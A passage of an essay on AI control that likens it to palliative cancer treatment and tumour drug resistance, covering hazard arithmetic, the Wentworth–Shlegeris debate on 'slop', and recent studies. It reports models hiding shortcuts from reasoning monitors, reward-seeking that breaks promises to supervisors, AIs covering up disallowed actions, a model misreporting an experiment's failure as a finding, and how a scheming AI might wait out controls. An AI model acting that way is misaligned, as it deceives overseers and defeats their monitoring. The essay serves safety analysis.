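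Chemotherapy cut the hazard rate by 23% but gained only six weeks, because the disease was killing people so quickly. The same proportional cut would gain far more time against a lower hazard. If the hazard of an AI catastrophe were a constant 20% a year, a 23% cut would add about a year and a half to an average wait of five years. At 2% a year, it would add about 15 years. To work out how much time a control measure gains, developers therefore need to know how high the risk was to begin with, as well as how much the measure reduces it.

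Six more weeks of life can still be worth having. The later analysis recommends offering chemotherapy to every patient who is fit enough and wants it. The analysis could not formally assess quality of life, although three of the trials reported that chemotherapy left it the same or better. The recommendation leaves the choice to the patient, who bears the side effects and gains the time. But a decision about AI control affects many people, and those who make it may not be the ones who bear its downsides.

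### Mistaking a delay for a cure

Many patients do not realise that their chemotherapy is palliative. Weeks, Catalano and colleagues (2012), in *Patients’ Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*, studied 1,193 people who had opted for chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had already spread at diagnosis. Interviewers asked the patients how likely they had thought a cure was after talking with their doctors. Chemotherapy does not cure these cancers, so the accurate answer was "not at all likely", but 69% of those with lung cancer and 81% of those with colorectal cancer did not give it.

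Those figures include people who thought a cure only "a little likely", did not know, or refused to answer, so they overstate how many expected to be cured. Other surveys have produced very different numbers. *Clinicians’ and Advanced Cancer Patients’ Estimates of Treatment Efficacy and Toxicity*, a study at several Spanish hospitals, found that 74% of patients with advanced cancer were wrong about whether treatment could cure them. In *Patients and family caregivers report high treatment expectations during palliative chemotherapy*, a much smaller study, only 21% of patients believed at the start of treatment that it would cure them. The smaller study suggests that some patients may hear that a cancer is "responding" and think they are being cured.

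Weeks and colleagues found that patients who gave their doctors a perfect score for communication were more likely to make this mistake than those who gave low scores. Patients who had finished their first course of chemotherapy were not significantly better informed than the rest. One explanation comes from an earlier study of conversations about cancer, in which doctors and patients moved quickly from the prognosis to treatment options and schedules, and this focus on treatment led to false optimism.

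AI control could have a similar effect. A company might regularly tell its board how many outputs it monitors, how many suspicious actions it has caught and how well its safeguards performed in tests. These reports could be accurate and still draw attention away from what the company will do once its models pass the capability threshold.

The mistake could also change decisions. Weeks and colleagues cite studies in which patients would accept toxic treatment for even a 1% chance of cure, but not for a substantially longer life if there was no chance of cure. A government might likewise allow rapid AI development if it believed control had solved the problem, but refuse if it understood that control only postponed it.

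Surveys of cancer patients are weak evidence about AI policy. Some patients may have known the truth and preferred to give a hopeful answer, and the researchers had no record of what the doctors had told them. The people who design AI controls are also more like the oncologists than the patients. In *Expectations concerning cancer treatment*, about three quarters of patients with advanced lung cancer had high expectations of a cure, compared with at most about a fifth of oncologists. Control researchers openly say that their measures will not hold forever. Executives, officials and the public are more likely to miss this, but the cancer surveys cannot show how many do.

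### Who gains from a delay

People alive now gain from a delay even if no cure ever comes. If the hazard is constant and catastrophe would come after five years on average, halving the hazard gives them another five years on average. The gain is limited because they would eventually die of something else.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, disagrees with random developer mostly about how likely superintelligence is to go well, and much less about whether people alive today should want more time. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence that went well would raise this to 1,400. Launching it immediately would then give people more expected years than never launching it, as long as the risk of its killing everyone was below about 97%. But if no cure is expected, that risk is practically 100%, and launching sooner would not give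 people longer lives. In Bostrom's model, too, it is best never to launch when the initial risk is extremely high and safety work achieves next to nothing.

If superintelligence might go well, delaying it means that some people die before they can benefit, about one in 40 each year on Bostrom's figures. A year's delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by roughly a fortieth, for example from 50% to a little over 51%. Slow safety progress can therefore be a reason to launch sooner, because waiting hardly improves the odds while people continue to die.

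Control measures let developers keep using and improving their models, whereas a halt postpones the benefits of AI along with the danger. Bostrom's case for speed therefore counts against control only to the extent that control makes the models less useful or delays their successors.

For later generations, what matters most is whether humanity survives in the end. When *c* is zero, halving the hazard does almost nothing for them. More people would be born during the extra years, but most of their lives would be short. But when *c* is 1%, halving the hazard nearly doubles the chance that later generations exist, from 5% to 9%.

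Later generations would also benefit from much longer waits than people alive today might accept. In a 2021 model by Binder, cited by Bostrom, the best time to launch superintelligence is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, the risk people run while they wait. For someone alive today, that hazard is mainly ordinary death, at about 2.5% a year, while for humanity as a whole it is extinction from causes other than superintelligence. If that extinction risk were 0.1% a year, waiting another year would be worthwhile even if it raised the chance of success only from 50% to just over 50.05%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity.

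The purely palliative case for control therefore rests on the benefit to people alive now. Someone who cares mainly about future generations and is sure that no cure will come has little reason to value control. Few people are that sure, and for anyone who isn't, even a small chance of a cure may matter more than the extra years.

### Could control suppress the danger indefinitely?

Treatment can keep some diseases from being fatal without curing them. HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, survives in long-lived immune cells even after years of treatment, and it usually returns within weeks if the patient stops taking the drugs. But people who start treatment early and stay on it can expect to live almost as long as anyone else. Tablets that block the protein driving chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, do much the same for most patients. Both diseases show that treatment can give a patient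 much more than a few extra months without a cure, but writers on AI control do not appear to have used either as a model.

Control would have to meet a very high standard to do the same. Humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving a century only if the hazard stayed at about 0.1% a year. At 1% a year, the chance would be 37%. Over a long enough time any constant hazard leads to catastrophe, so the hazard would have to keep falling, and fast. If it started at 20% a year and halved every year, the chance of never having a catastrophe would be about 75%, but if it halved only every five years, the chance would be about 24%.

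Controls could reduce the hazard in this way only if they improved faster than the models at every level of capability, including superintelligence, and no one claims they will. HIV is easier to suppress because the drugs stop the virus from copying itself. A virus that isn't copying itself hardly evolves, whereas developers can keep training stronger models while AI control is in place.

The controls would also have to cover every developer, because a single uncontrolled superintelligence could endanger everyone. HIV drugs, by contrast, keep a patient well whether or not other people take them. The controls could never lapse for long, either. Someone who stops taking HIV drugs for a few weeks can usually restart them and recover, but people might never regain control of a superintelligence that escaped during a lapse.

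Governments could make the task much easier by permanently keeping AI below the capability threshold, so that controls had to deal only with models they could handle. The controls would then resemble a patient's daily tablets, but safety would depend mainly on limiting capabilities.

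## What would have to be achieved in the time gained?

If controls will eventually fail, people need to use the time gained to reach a position where they no longer depend on controls. Most control researchers hope to do this by using untrusted AIs to do safety research. These AIs, while controlled, would help build trustworthy successors, and developers could then lift the controls.

This plan makes control a bridging treatment, like chemotherapy before CAR-T therapy. But the chemotherapy only has to hold the lymphoma back, whereas controlled AIs would also have to do much of the laboratory's work. Control could therefore prevent every disaster it was meant to prevent, and the plan could still fail because the AIs' research was no good.

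### What the successors would have to be like

In the discussion of *The Case Against AI Control Research*, one critic argued that control can help only if AIs come up with new research agendas. The critic wrote that most people in AI safety do not think unassisted humans are on track to align very superintelligent AIs within ten years, so any method that exists by then would probably depend on the AIs' own ideas.

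Greenblatt favours a more modest exit plan, which is to build trustworthy AIs that are capable enough "to obsolete all humans working on safety" but not superintelligent. They would have to pursue people's interests on hard, open-ended tasks without conspiring against them, do those tasks competently, and be wise. Greenblatt does not think developers need new research agendas to make such AIs substantially more likely. The AIs would then take over the problem of aligning superintelligence.

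This aim has the practical advantage that developers can build a roughly human-level AI and watch it work for months before they rely on it, which they cannot safely do with a superintelligence. But much then depends on the decision to trust it. If the successors mean well but are mediocre researchers, they may pass their mistakes on to the next generation with nobody left to notice. The critic accepted that Greenblatt's aim made the plan much better but was still nervous, because the routes that would justify the most trust also have the most unsolved research questions.

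Some people reject a handover even to trustworthy AIs. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute about whether AI companies are in effect planning to let AIs take charge. Jan Leike denies that the companies have silently agreed to this. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants humans to stay in control by monitoring AIs and keeping aligned ones ahead of misaligned ones, though he says the current path does not lead there. Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to a handover is worse or unstable, except not building superintelligence.

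Under Greenblatt's plan, humans hand over safety research to AIs, which is much less than letting them run the world. But once humans can no longer check that research, they will have to trust the AIs' judgment about whether the next system is safe to build. People who are unwilling to do that need controls that last as long as powerful AI does, rather than controls that only gain time.

*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* doubts that there will be a distinct period for control to cover. AI abilities are uneven and many companies deploy AI at once, so there may be no clear gap between the first expert-level AI researcher and the widespread use of powerful AI agents. Findings also take time to put into practice. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that data has not changed, in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. The essay recommends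 spending a fixed, high share of computing power on safety throughout, instead of waiting for an AI scientist to solve the problem. If the essay is right about the delays, control has to gain enough time for the AIs to make their findings and for companies to adopt them.

### Why Wentworth expects the research to fail

John Wentworth simplifies the future into two stages, early transformative AI and then superintelligence. He thinks superintelligence will probably kill or permanently disempower everyone unless people first solve some hard technical problems that nobody currently knows how to solve. Early AI is much weaker, so it is unlikely to kill everyone itself. Whether it solves the problems of the next stage matters most.

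In the failure Wentworth considers most typical, a company asks its early AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces what he calls slop, a proposal that looks fine at first glance but does not work. The company cannot test the proposal without building the dangerous system, and its safety team has experience only with weaker models. The company concludes that it has a solution, lets the AI improve itself, and discovers too late that the proposal does not work. Its controls on the AI could work perfectly throughout without preventing this, because the AI never deceives anyone or sabotages the work.

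Wentworth describes several variations. Managers may never ask for the research, or may want a safety team only for appearances. A large organisation may simplify a good idea until it no longer works. A sycophantic AI may supply clever arguments for whatever the team already believes. Asking the AI to criticise its own proposal may not help, because finding arguments that convince a particular group of researchers is easier than solving the problem. Establishing that the AI is not scheming would not help either, since an honest AI can be wrong.

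He concludes that control research, which deals with scheming in early AI, addresses only a small part of the danger. He says many researchers put the chance of doom at 2% to 20% because that is how likely they think early AI is to scheme successfully. He finds this range sensible for that risk alone. Adding more stages between early AI and superintelligence does not make the plan work, because each generation then has to get the next one to do good safety research, up to superintelligence.

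Wentworth expects the same AIs to make real breakthroughs in physics and biology and to produce slop about alignment. A reader had asked whether solving old puzzles in those two fields would show that AIs can produce more than slop. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that evaluators approve of. An answer that appeals to the evaluators' biases may score higher than a good one if they cannot check it. On this view, AI's success with unsolved problems in mathematics is no reassurance about alignment, because proofs are unusually easy to check.

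Another reader objected that several of these are failures of leadership that would ruin any technical safety work. Wentworth replied that organisations and regulators find it much easier to act well when technical understanding is deep, as it is in electrical engineering. He also accepted that other areas of AI safety share the problem to some extent. His argument is therefore a criticism of much current alignment research as well as of control.

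### Shlegeris's reply

Shlegeris called the post a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but found it very unconvincing as a reason to give control less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. He thought that if early AIs are scheming, it is clearly valuable to prevent them from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale. He admitted that he had not justified a numerical estimate of that value, which would require detailed forecasts, for example of whether an escaped AI might force developers to build an uncontrollable superintelligence that they would otherwise not have built.

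He also said that getting useful research out of scheming AIs is part of control, although until then Redwood had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes. This narrows the gap between the two positions, because slop and scheming can be hard to tell apart. A schemer could do poor safety research on purpose and let people mistake it for incompetence.

The two also disagreed about how easily developers could catch false answers. Shlegeris suggested asking an AI to justify its answer, asking the question again in a different form, and comparing the results, since even a very clever liar would struggle to stay consistent. Wentworth replied that false answers are likely to be natural mistakes, such as those most human experts already make. An AI could make the same mistake every time, with the usual arguments for it. Shlegeris's check is therefore better at detecting an AI that occasionally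 lies than one that has learned to agree with its evaluators.

About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found what they disagreed about but had not debated it. Wentworth expects scheming in early AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth added that it was fine to leave this undebated, because not every debate is worth having.

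Wentworth worried little about early scheming partly because simply reading a model's written reasoning might still work well enough. Since then, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, has reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey adds that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These reports do not reduce the risk of slop, but they make it harder to assume that misbehaviour in early AI will be easy to find and fix. That favours Shlegeris on the point the two left open, although covering up one action is very different from pursuing a hidden long-term plan.

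### What the two stages imply in numbers

A commenter illustrated Wentworth's two stages with made-up numbers. In this example, early AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and superintelligence, if people get that far, has a 99% chance. Spending a billion dollars on control would reduce the risk from early AI from 10% to 5%, while spending a billion on alignment would reduce the risk from superintelligence from 99% to 98%. The first three rows of the table are the commenter's, and the last two are additional cases.

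| Case | Risk from early AI | Risk from superintelligence | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra spending | 10% | 99% | 0.9% |
| A billion dollars on control | 5% | 99% | 0.95% |
| A billion dollars on alignment | 10% | 98% | 1.8% |
| Perfect control | 0 | 99% | 1% |
| Control that also improves alignment research | 5% | 98% | 1.9% |

The commenter took this as an answer to Wentworth and concluded that people should spend billions on both. Even the smaller gain, an extra 0.05 percentage points in the chance of survival, is worth 4 million lives on average in a population of eight billion, or about $250 per life. But the same money does 18 times as much good when spent on alignment, which supports Wentworth's main point. No amount of spending on control could make up the difference, because even perfect control would raise the chance of survival only to 1%.

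This result depends heavily on the assumed 99% risk from superintelligence. The commenter assumed that a billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of surviving whichever stage it is spent on. Doubling the odds nearly doubles a 1% chance of survival but adds only about five percentage points to a 90% chance. If the risk from superintelligence were 50%, alignment spending would cut it to about 33% and do six times as much good as control spending. If both risks were 10%, the two would be equally useful. The commenter also assumed that the two fields are similarly neglected and tractable. Someone who thinks nobody can usefully work on aligning superintelligence yet would expect much less from alignment spending.

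The numbers also treat the two risks as independent, whereas the main hope for control is that safer work with early AI will lower the risk from superintelligence. Even a very small reduction would matter. Cutting the second risk from 99% to 98.9% adds 0.09 percentage points to the chance of survival, almost twice as much as halving the first. If control cut it to 98%, as in the last row, control would be the better investment. Wentworth would reply that control has little effect on the second risk, because slop is what spoils the research. And if control instead made people slightly overconfident and raised the second risk to 99.1%, it would do more harm than good.

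### Faster safety research and faster capability research

Even AIs that do excellent research might not help, because companies can also use them to build superintelligence sooner. One commenter objected that techniques for getting useful work out of AIs would speed up capability research at least as much as alignment research, so they might not close the gap between the two and could widen it. Shlegeris answered that this objection applies to anything that gives developers more options during that period, "which isn't to say that it's wrong". The commenter replied that it counts against most alignment plans that do not include a pause at some point.

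Suppose that, at today's speed, people need ten more years to learn how to align a superintelligence and five to build one. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, superintelligence still arrives first, in six months, while the method for aligning it takes a year. Alignment comes first only if AI speeds up alignment research more than twice as much as capability research. But the shortfall has shrunk from five years to six months. A six-month halt would now be enough if safety research continued during it, and governments might agree to that more readily than to a five-year halt. Equal acceleration can therefore be useful, but mainly to people who expect to get a pause. The commenter said much the same, and would have thought better of control if its advocates had made a pause an explicit part of their strategy.

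Controlled AIs might help bring about a halt. Another reader suggested that they could produce convincing evidence of the dangers of racing to superintelligence, which might make people act more cautiously. Slop is less of a problem here, since experiments that demonstrate a danger in existing models are much easier to check than proposals for aligning future ones. The same reader worried that control techniques might also inspire overconfidence.

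Control might speed up safety research more than capability research if scheming AIs were more inclined to sabotage safety work. Such sabotage might also be harder to catch, because success is harder to measure in safety research. One person replied that getting work out of scheming AIs speeds up the development of superintelligence only to the extent that they would otherwise have sabotaged it. But a misaligned AI could also have reason to hold back capability research, since a later superintelligence with different aims might wipe it out too. Nobody in the discussion had a good argument for which effect is larger.

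### What AI researchers can do now

Recent tests support Wentworth's distinction between research that people can easily check and research that they can't. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results. On eight AI research tasks, the model being tested chose the experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried them out. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. The study also gave the tasks to 24 human experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

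Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this human baseline, so it typically needed less than half as much computing time to reach the same score. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even its lower end is above the human baseline. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, measured against the experts', has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. A bridge to trustworthy AI needs speed when time is short, but it also needs solutions that are good enough to work.

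Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback, and they supplied the research problems themselves. Most of the areas they name, such as choosing training data, are ordinary model development, although one is making models resist adversarial prompts. When they put their estimate into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, a substitution they call naive, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The skills that would help controlled AIs finish the bridge could therefore also shorten the time available by more than a year and a half.

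AI can already do some safety research better than people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of a model, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. The agents' methods also worked on a benchmark held back for testing and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

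These were known failures with public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues contrast them with alignment problems that are hard to supervise, where people with flawed judgement could miss an AI's errors. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) also notes that measuring the success of alignment research is far harder than measuring common failures. A developer can count how often a model deceives people in a test, but has no similar way to show that a plan for aligning superintelligence will work.

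Models do much worse when they have to judge which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced safety researchers. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to guessing, though they were among the best models at general agentic work.

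The difference between 60% and 77% is uncertain, because the models' scores could be off by about 10 points. The comparison also measures agreement with people, who may be wrong about which proposals would succeed. The estimated agreement among the researchers was 53% before they discussed their disagreements. Baig and colleagues reached 77% partly by keeping only the pairs with confident and clearly different ratings. If experts find safety proposals this hard to judge, they may also struggle to recognise slop. Training models to match their preferences could make this worse by rewarding proposals that researchers like, whether or not they are sound.

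A similar pattern appears in political economy. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

The best models are useful for ordinary research work but still need checking. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for any plan that relies on AIs to criticise their own proposals.

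An earlier round of the same tests produced a small example of slop. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Nothing suggests it meant to mislead anyone. Epoch's staff could find the mistake by looking at how the experiment had gone, but a mistake in a plan for aligning superintelligence might not show up until someone built a superintelligence.

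These weaknesses may not last. The leading models in that October round, including Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65%, and Fable 5.1's successor scored 17 points higher in November. Epoch has also dropped a basic chart-making task from the tests because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Wentworth's argument allows for models getting better at research, but it requires them to improve more slowly where people cannot check the results. A year of better scores on checkable tasks would be compatible with that.

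### Whether good behaviour carries over

For Greenblatt's exit plan to work, developers also need to know that an AI which behaves well in tests will behave well after they hand over to it. In experiments on older Claude models, Kutasov and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) found that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. This worked even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma oneself. It also helped to train on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why. But training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score without improving the results of separate audits, so a company that relied on the test alone would have wrongly thought it had fixed the problem.

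Lindsey is more pessimistic overall, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the better results, since some kinds of training can carry over well even if most do not. But developers need separate evidence for each new situation where they want to rely on a model. The methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found carried over to larger models and longer audits, but in those cases people could still measure whether the model had behaved badly. After a handover, the AIs would be doing safety research that people could no longer check, and developers cannot test that situation in advance while still being able to see whether it went wrong.

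## Do AI systems become resistant to controls as tumours do to drugs?

Tumours become resistant through natural selection, as the cells that survive a drug multiply. AI controls can fail in a similar way if developers accidentally train a model to hide its misbehaviour. Unlike a cell, a capable model might also find out how its controls work and plan a way round them.

### How tumours become resistant

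In the 1960s, Howard Skipper and his colleagues found in mice with leukaemia that a dose of chemotherapy tends to kill a constant fraction of the cells sensitive to it, however many there are. A single high dose was more likely to cure the mice than small daily doses, even though the daily doses added up to more of the drug (Strobl, Gallaher and colleagues, 2023, *Treatment of evolving cancers will require dynamic decision support*).

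Suppose a tumour has a billion cells and each cycle of treatment kills 99% of those remaining. If the tumour doesn't regrow between cycles, five cycles would leave 0.1 cells on average, so about nine patients in ten would have no cancer cells left. Repeating the treatment can cure the patient if every cell is sensitive to the drug.

If one cell in a million is resistant, a tumour of a billion cells starts with a thousand resistant cells, and no number of chemotherapy cycles will remove them. The patient seems to do well at first because the tumour as a whole is shrinking. Cameron describes the same pattern in *Mathematical modelling of tumour response in primary breast cancer*, with resistant cells growing throughout. After about 20 doublings, the resistant cells form a tumour as large as the original. A stronger drug would kill the sensitive cells faster but would not postpone this relapse.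 If a share *f* of the cells is resistant from the start, and these cells grow as fast as the others did, the drug can delay relapse by at most log₂(1/*f*) doubling times.

A good early response to treatment can be misleading. According to Strobl and colleagues, more than 75% of adults treated for acute lymphoblastic leukaemia have no detectable disease after four to six weeks, but only about 30% are cured.

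At the end of the 1970s, James Goldie and Andrew Coldman worked out how likely a tumour is to contain a resistant cell. If no cells die, a tumour that grows from one cell to *N* cells has gone through *N* − 1 divisions. If each division has a small chance *μ* of producing a resistant cell, then:

chance that no resistant cell exists = exp(−*μ*(*N* − 1))

With *μ* at one in a million, this chance is about 90% for a tumour of 100,000 cells, 37% for a million cells and nearly zero for ten million. *Mechanisms of Drug Resistance in Veterinary Oncology* uses the same mutation rate and notes that a million cells take up only about a cubic millimetre. The same drug can cure a small tumour but only delay a large one. This is a reason to start treatment early and to combine drugs, because a cell that resists one may still be sensitive to another. But combining two drugs helps less if a single mutation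 can protect a cell against both, a possibility that *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy* includes in its calculations.

These models fit some cancers much better than others. According to *Battling Chemoresistance in Cancer*, the constant-fraction rule works well for lymphomas and for germ cell tumours, such as most testicular cancers, which chemotherapy often cures. The evidence for Goldie and Coldman's advice is weaker. Early studies of breast cancer found that patients did worse if chemotherapy started late after surgery, but Strobl and colleagues report that larger studies found less evidence of harm from delay. *Therapy's Shadow*, a history of research on resistance, adds that the advice mostly justified what oncologists were already doing. Anyone who applies the theory to AI could make the same mistake of using it to justify measures they already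 favoured.

### What selection would mean for AI

Monitoring causes selection only when developers use the results to decide which models to keep or which behaviour to reinforce. Otherwise, a finished model stays the same whether or not the monitor catches it misbehaving.

Developers select among models when they discard those that fail an audit. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate models are misaligned and the audit can detect eight of them. Discarding those eight leaves two misaligned models among 92, so the chance of picking a misaligned one falls from 10% to about 2%. Repeating the same audit won't lower it further, just as more of the same drug doesn't kill resistant cells. Unlike resistant cells, the two remaining models don't multiply unless developers use them to build new models.

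Training offers a closer parallel. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a huge number of tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If one attempt in a million found a shortcut that the grader could not detect, ten million attempts would almost certainly include at least one that did, by the same arithmetic as Goldie and Coldman's. A single such attempt may still have no lasting effect, because the shortcut becomes more common only if training reinforces it strongly enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

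Penalising visible misbehaviour risks teaching a model to hide it instead of behaving better, because the grader scores both the same.

Google found an example when a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning during one training run, as described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

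If these figures all describe the same shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by how often its reasoning mentioned shortcuts would have seen an improvement, even though it was taking more of them.

The run was small and not part of any production model, so it does not show how Gemini 4 Argon behaves. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, but it does not show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts. The silence also does not prove that the model was trying to deceive anyone, since training may just have made certain words less likely.

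Misleading reasoning can also appear when developers don't make this mistake. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used a common penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour during training. The model learned to take shortcuts while its reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that hidden shortcuts could spread while a model's ordinary scores stayed the same or even improved, much as resistant cells can multiply inside a shrinking tumour. It also found that some shortcuts became harder to remove once the model had learned them.

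Selection can also work in the developers' favour. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that training models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved their behaviour in other areas, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Whether training makes a model harder to control therefore depends on what the training rewards.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

Training could also teach a model the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because graders mostly reward what developers want, so a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one usually behave identically.

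To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed about their graders. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

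| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Beliefs about the grader thus mattered far more late in training. The late version's reasoning often showed that it was choosing what the grader rewarded. Another 14 coding tests set the grader's preferences about coding style against those of users or developers. On these, the tendency to side with the grader also grew on average, though the amount varied by test. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the results changed little during training.

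This is stronger evidence than a model's remarks about its grader, because the two copies differed only in the documents they had learned from. But it comes mainly from one training run, and we can infer little from it about the released o3, which did have safety training. It also doesn't show why the models sided with the grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might seek approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding retraining, and only the second would be scheming.

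Reward-seeking may be very hard to train away. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores as well as an aligned one, so training doesn't penalise it. If developers add a new test, the model can also learn what that test rewards. The closest equivalent in a tumour is probably a cell with a molecular pump that expels many different drugs. Doctors have tried blocking these pumps during chemotherapy, with little or no benefit, which suggests that tumours have other ways to resist.

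Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* discusses a broader group of AIs that pursue whatever gets them selected. It describes them as safer than schemers in some ways, but predicts that they will do good work only where people can easily verify the results. They could therefore pass every test and still produce the kind of useless safety research that Wentworth fears.

### Evasion without selection

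Resistant tumour cells arise by chance, without any understanding of the treatment, and the drug kills most of the others. A capable AI could instead learn about its controls from documents, code or its own experience, and behave well until it had a good chance of getting past them. It would not need a large population of variants or a series of failed attempts. Shear's description of control as a contest with an increasingly sophisticated enemy therefore fits a scheming AI much better than a tumour.

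How much developers can learn from a good safety record depends on whether the model is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. Suppose it isn't, and has the same small chance of misbehaving on every task, and developers would notice if it did. After 1,000 tasks without an incident, they could be 95% confident that the chance was below about 0.3%. But a model that is waiting would behave well on all 1,000 tasks anyway, so the record would be almost no evidence of what it will do later.

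Selection is usually easier to spot than planned evasion because it takes time. Google could see the share of silent shortcuts rise during training. A planned evasion might produce no trend before the attempt.

Waiting has risks for the AI too. Developers might retrain or replace it before a good opportunity comes, and it might mistake a test for a real opportunity. It would also have to hide its aims in every copy and every conversation, even if the copies could not share memories. The studies by Google and by Højmark and colleagues do not show this kind of patience, since a model that breaks a promise because it thinks the grader will approve is responding to its immediate task.

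An AI's ability to understand controls can make them more effective, because an AI that expects to be caught may not misbehave. OpenAI has published reasoning in which a model considered ignoring an instruction not to use code, realised that someone could inspect what it had done, and decided to comply. Doctors cannot deter a tumour in this way, because a drug works only on the cells it reaches, whereas the possibility of an inspection can influence a model on every task, including those that nobody inspects. This illustrates Carlsmith's point that developers can make going rogue less attractive without changing an AI's motivations. Deterrence stops working once the AI is confident that it would get away with misbehaving.

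### What developers can do that doctors cannot

Developers can test exact copies of a model under different conditions, as Højmark and colleagues did, whereas an oncologist cannot give the same patient two treatments and compare the results. Developers can also run a copy through thousands of simulated opportunities to misbehave, although a capable model may realise that they are simulated.

Developers can examine a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes reason about graders without writing it down, and that researchers can recover this reasoning only from activity inside the model. Such methods might detect a model that has learned not to write this reasoning down, unless developers also train the model to evade them.

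If developers find that a model has learned during training to hide its shortcuts, they can go back to a version saved before that happened, change the training and try again. A doctor who discovers that a tumour has become resistant can switch drugs but can't return the tumour to its earlier state. Google's silent shortcuts are therefore a much less serious problem if the company notices them in time and can afford to repeat the training run.

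The deployed copies of a model are also identical, whereas the billions of cells in a tumour may differ. If developers catch one copy misbehaving, they learn something about all the others and can withdraw them together. But a method of evasion that works for one copy will probably work for the rest, while a mutation that protects one tumour cell does not protect its neighbours.

All these advantages depend on developers noticing the problem while they still control the model. Developers cannot withdraw stolen copies or a model whose weights they have published. They may also be reluctant to withdraw a profitable model over a suspicion they cannot confirm.

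### Holding back the dose

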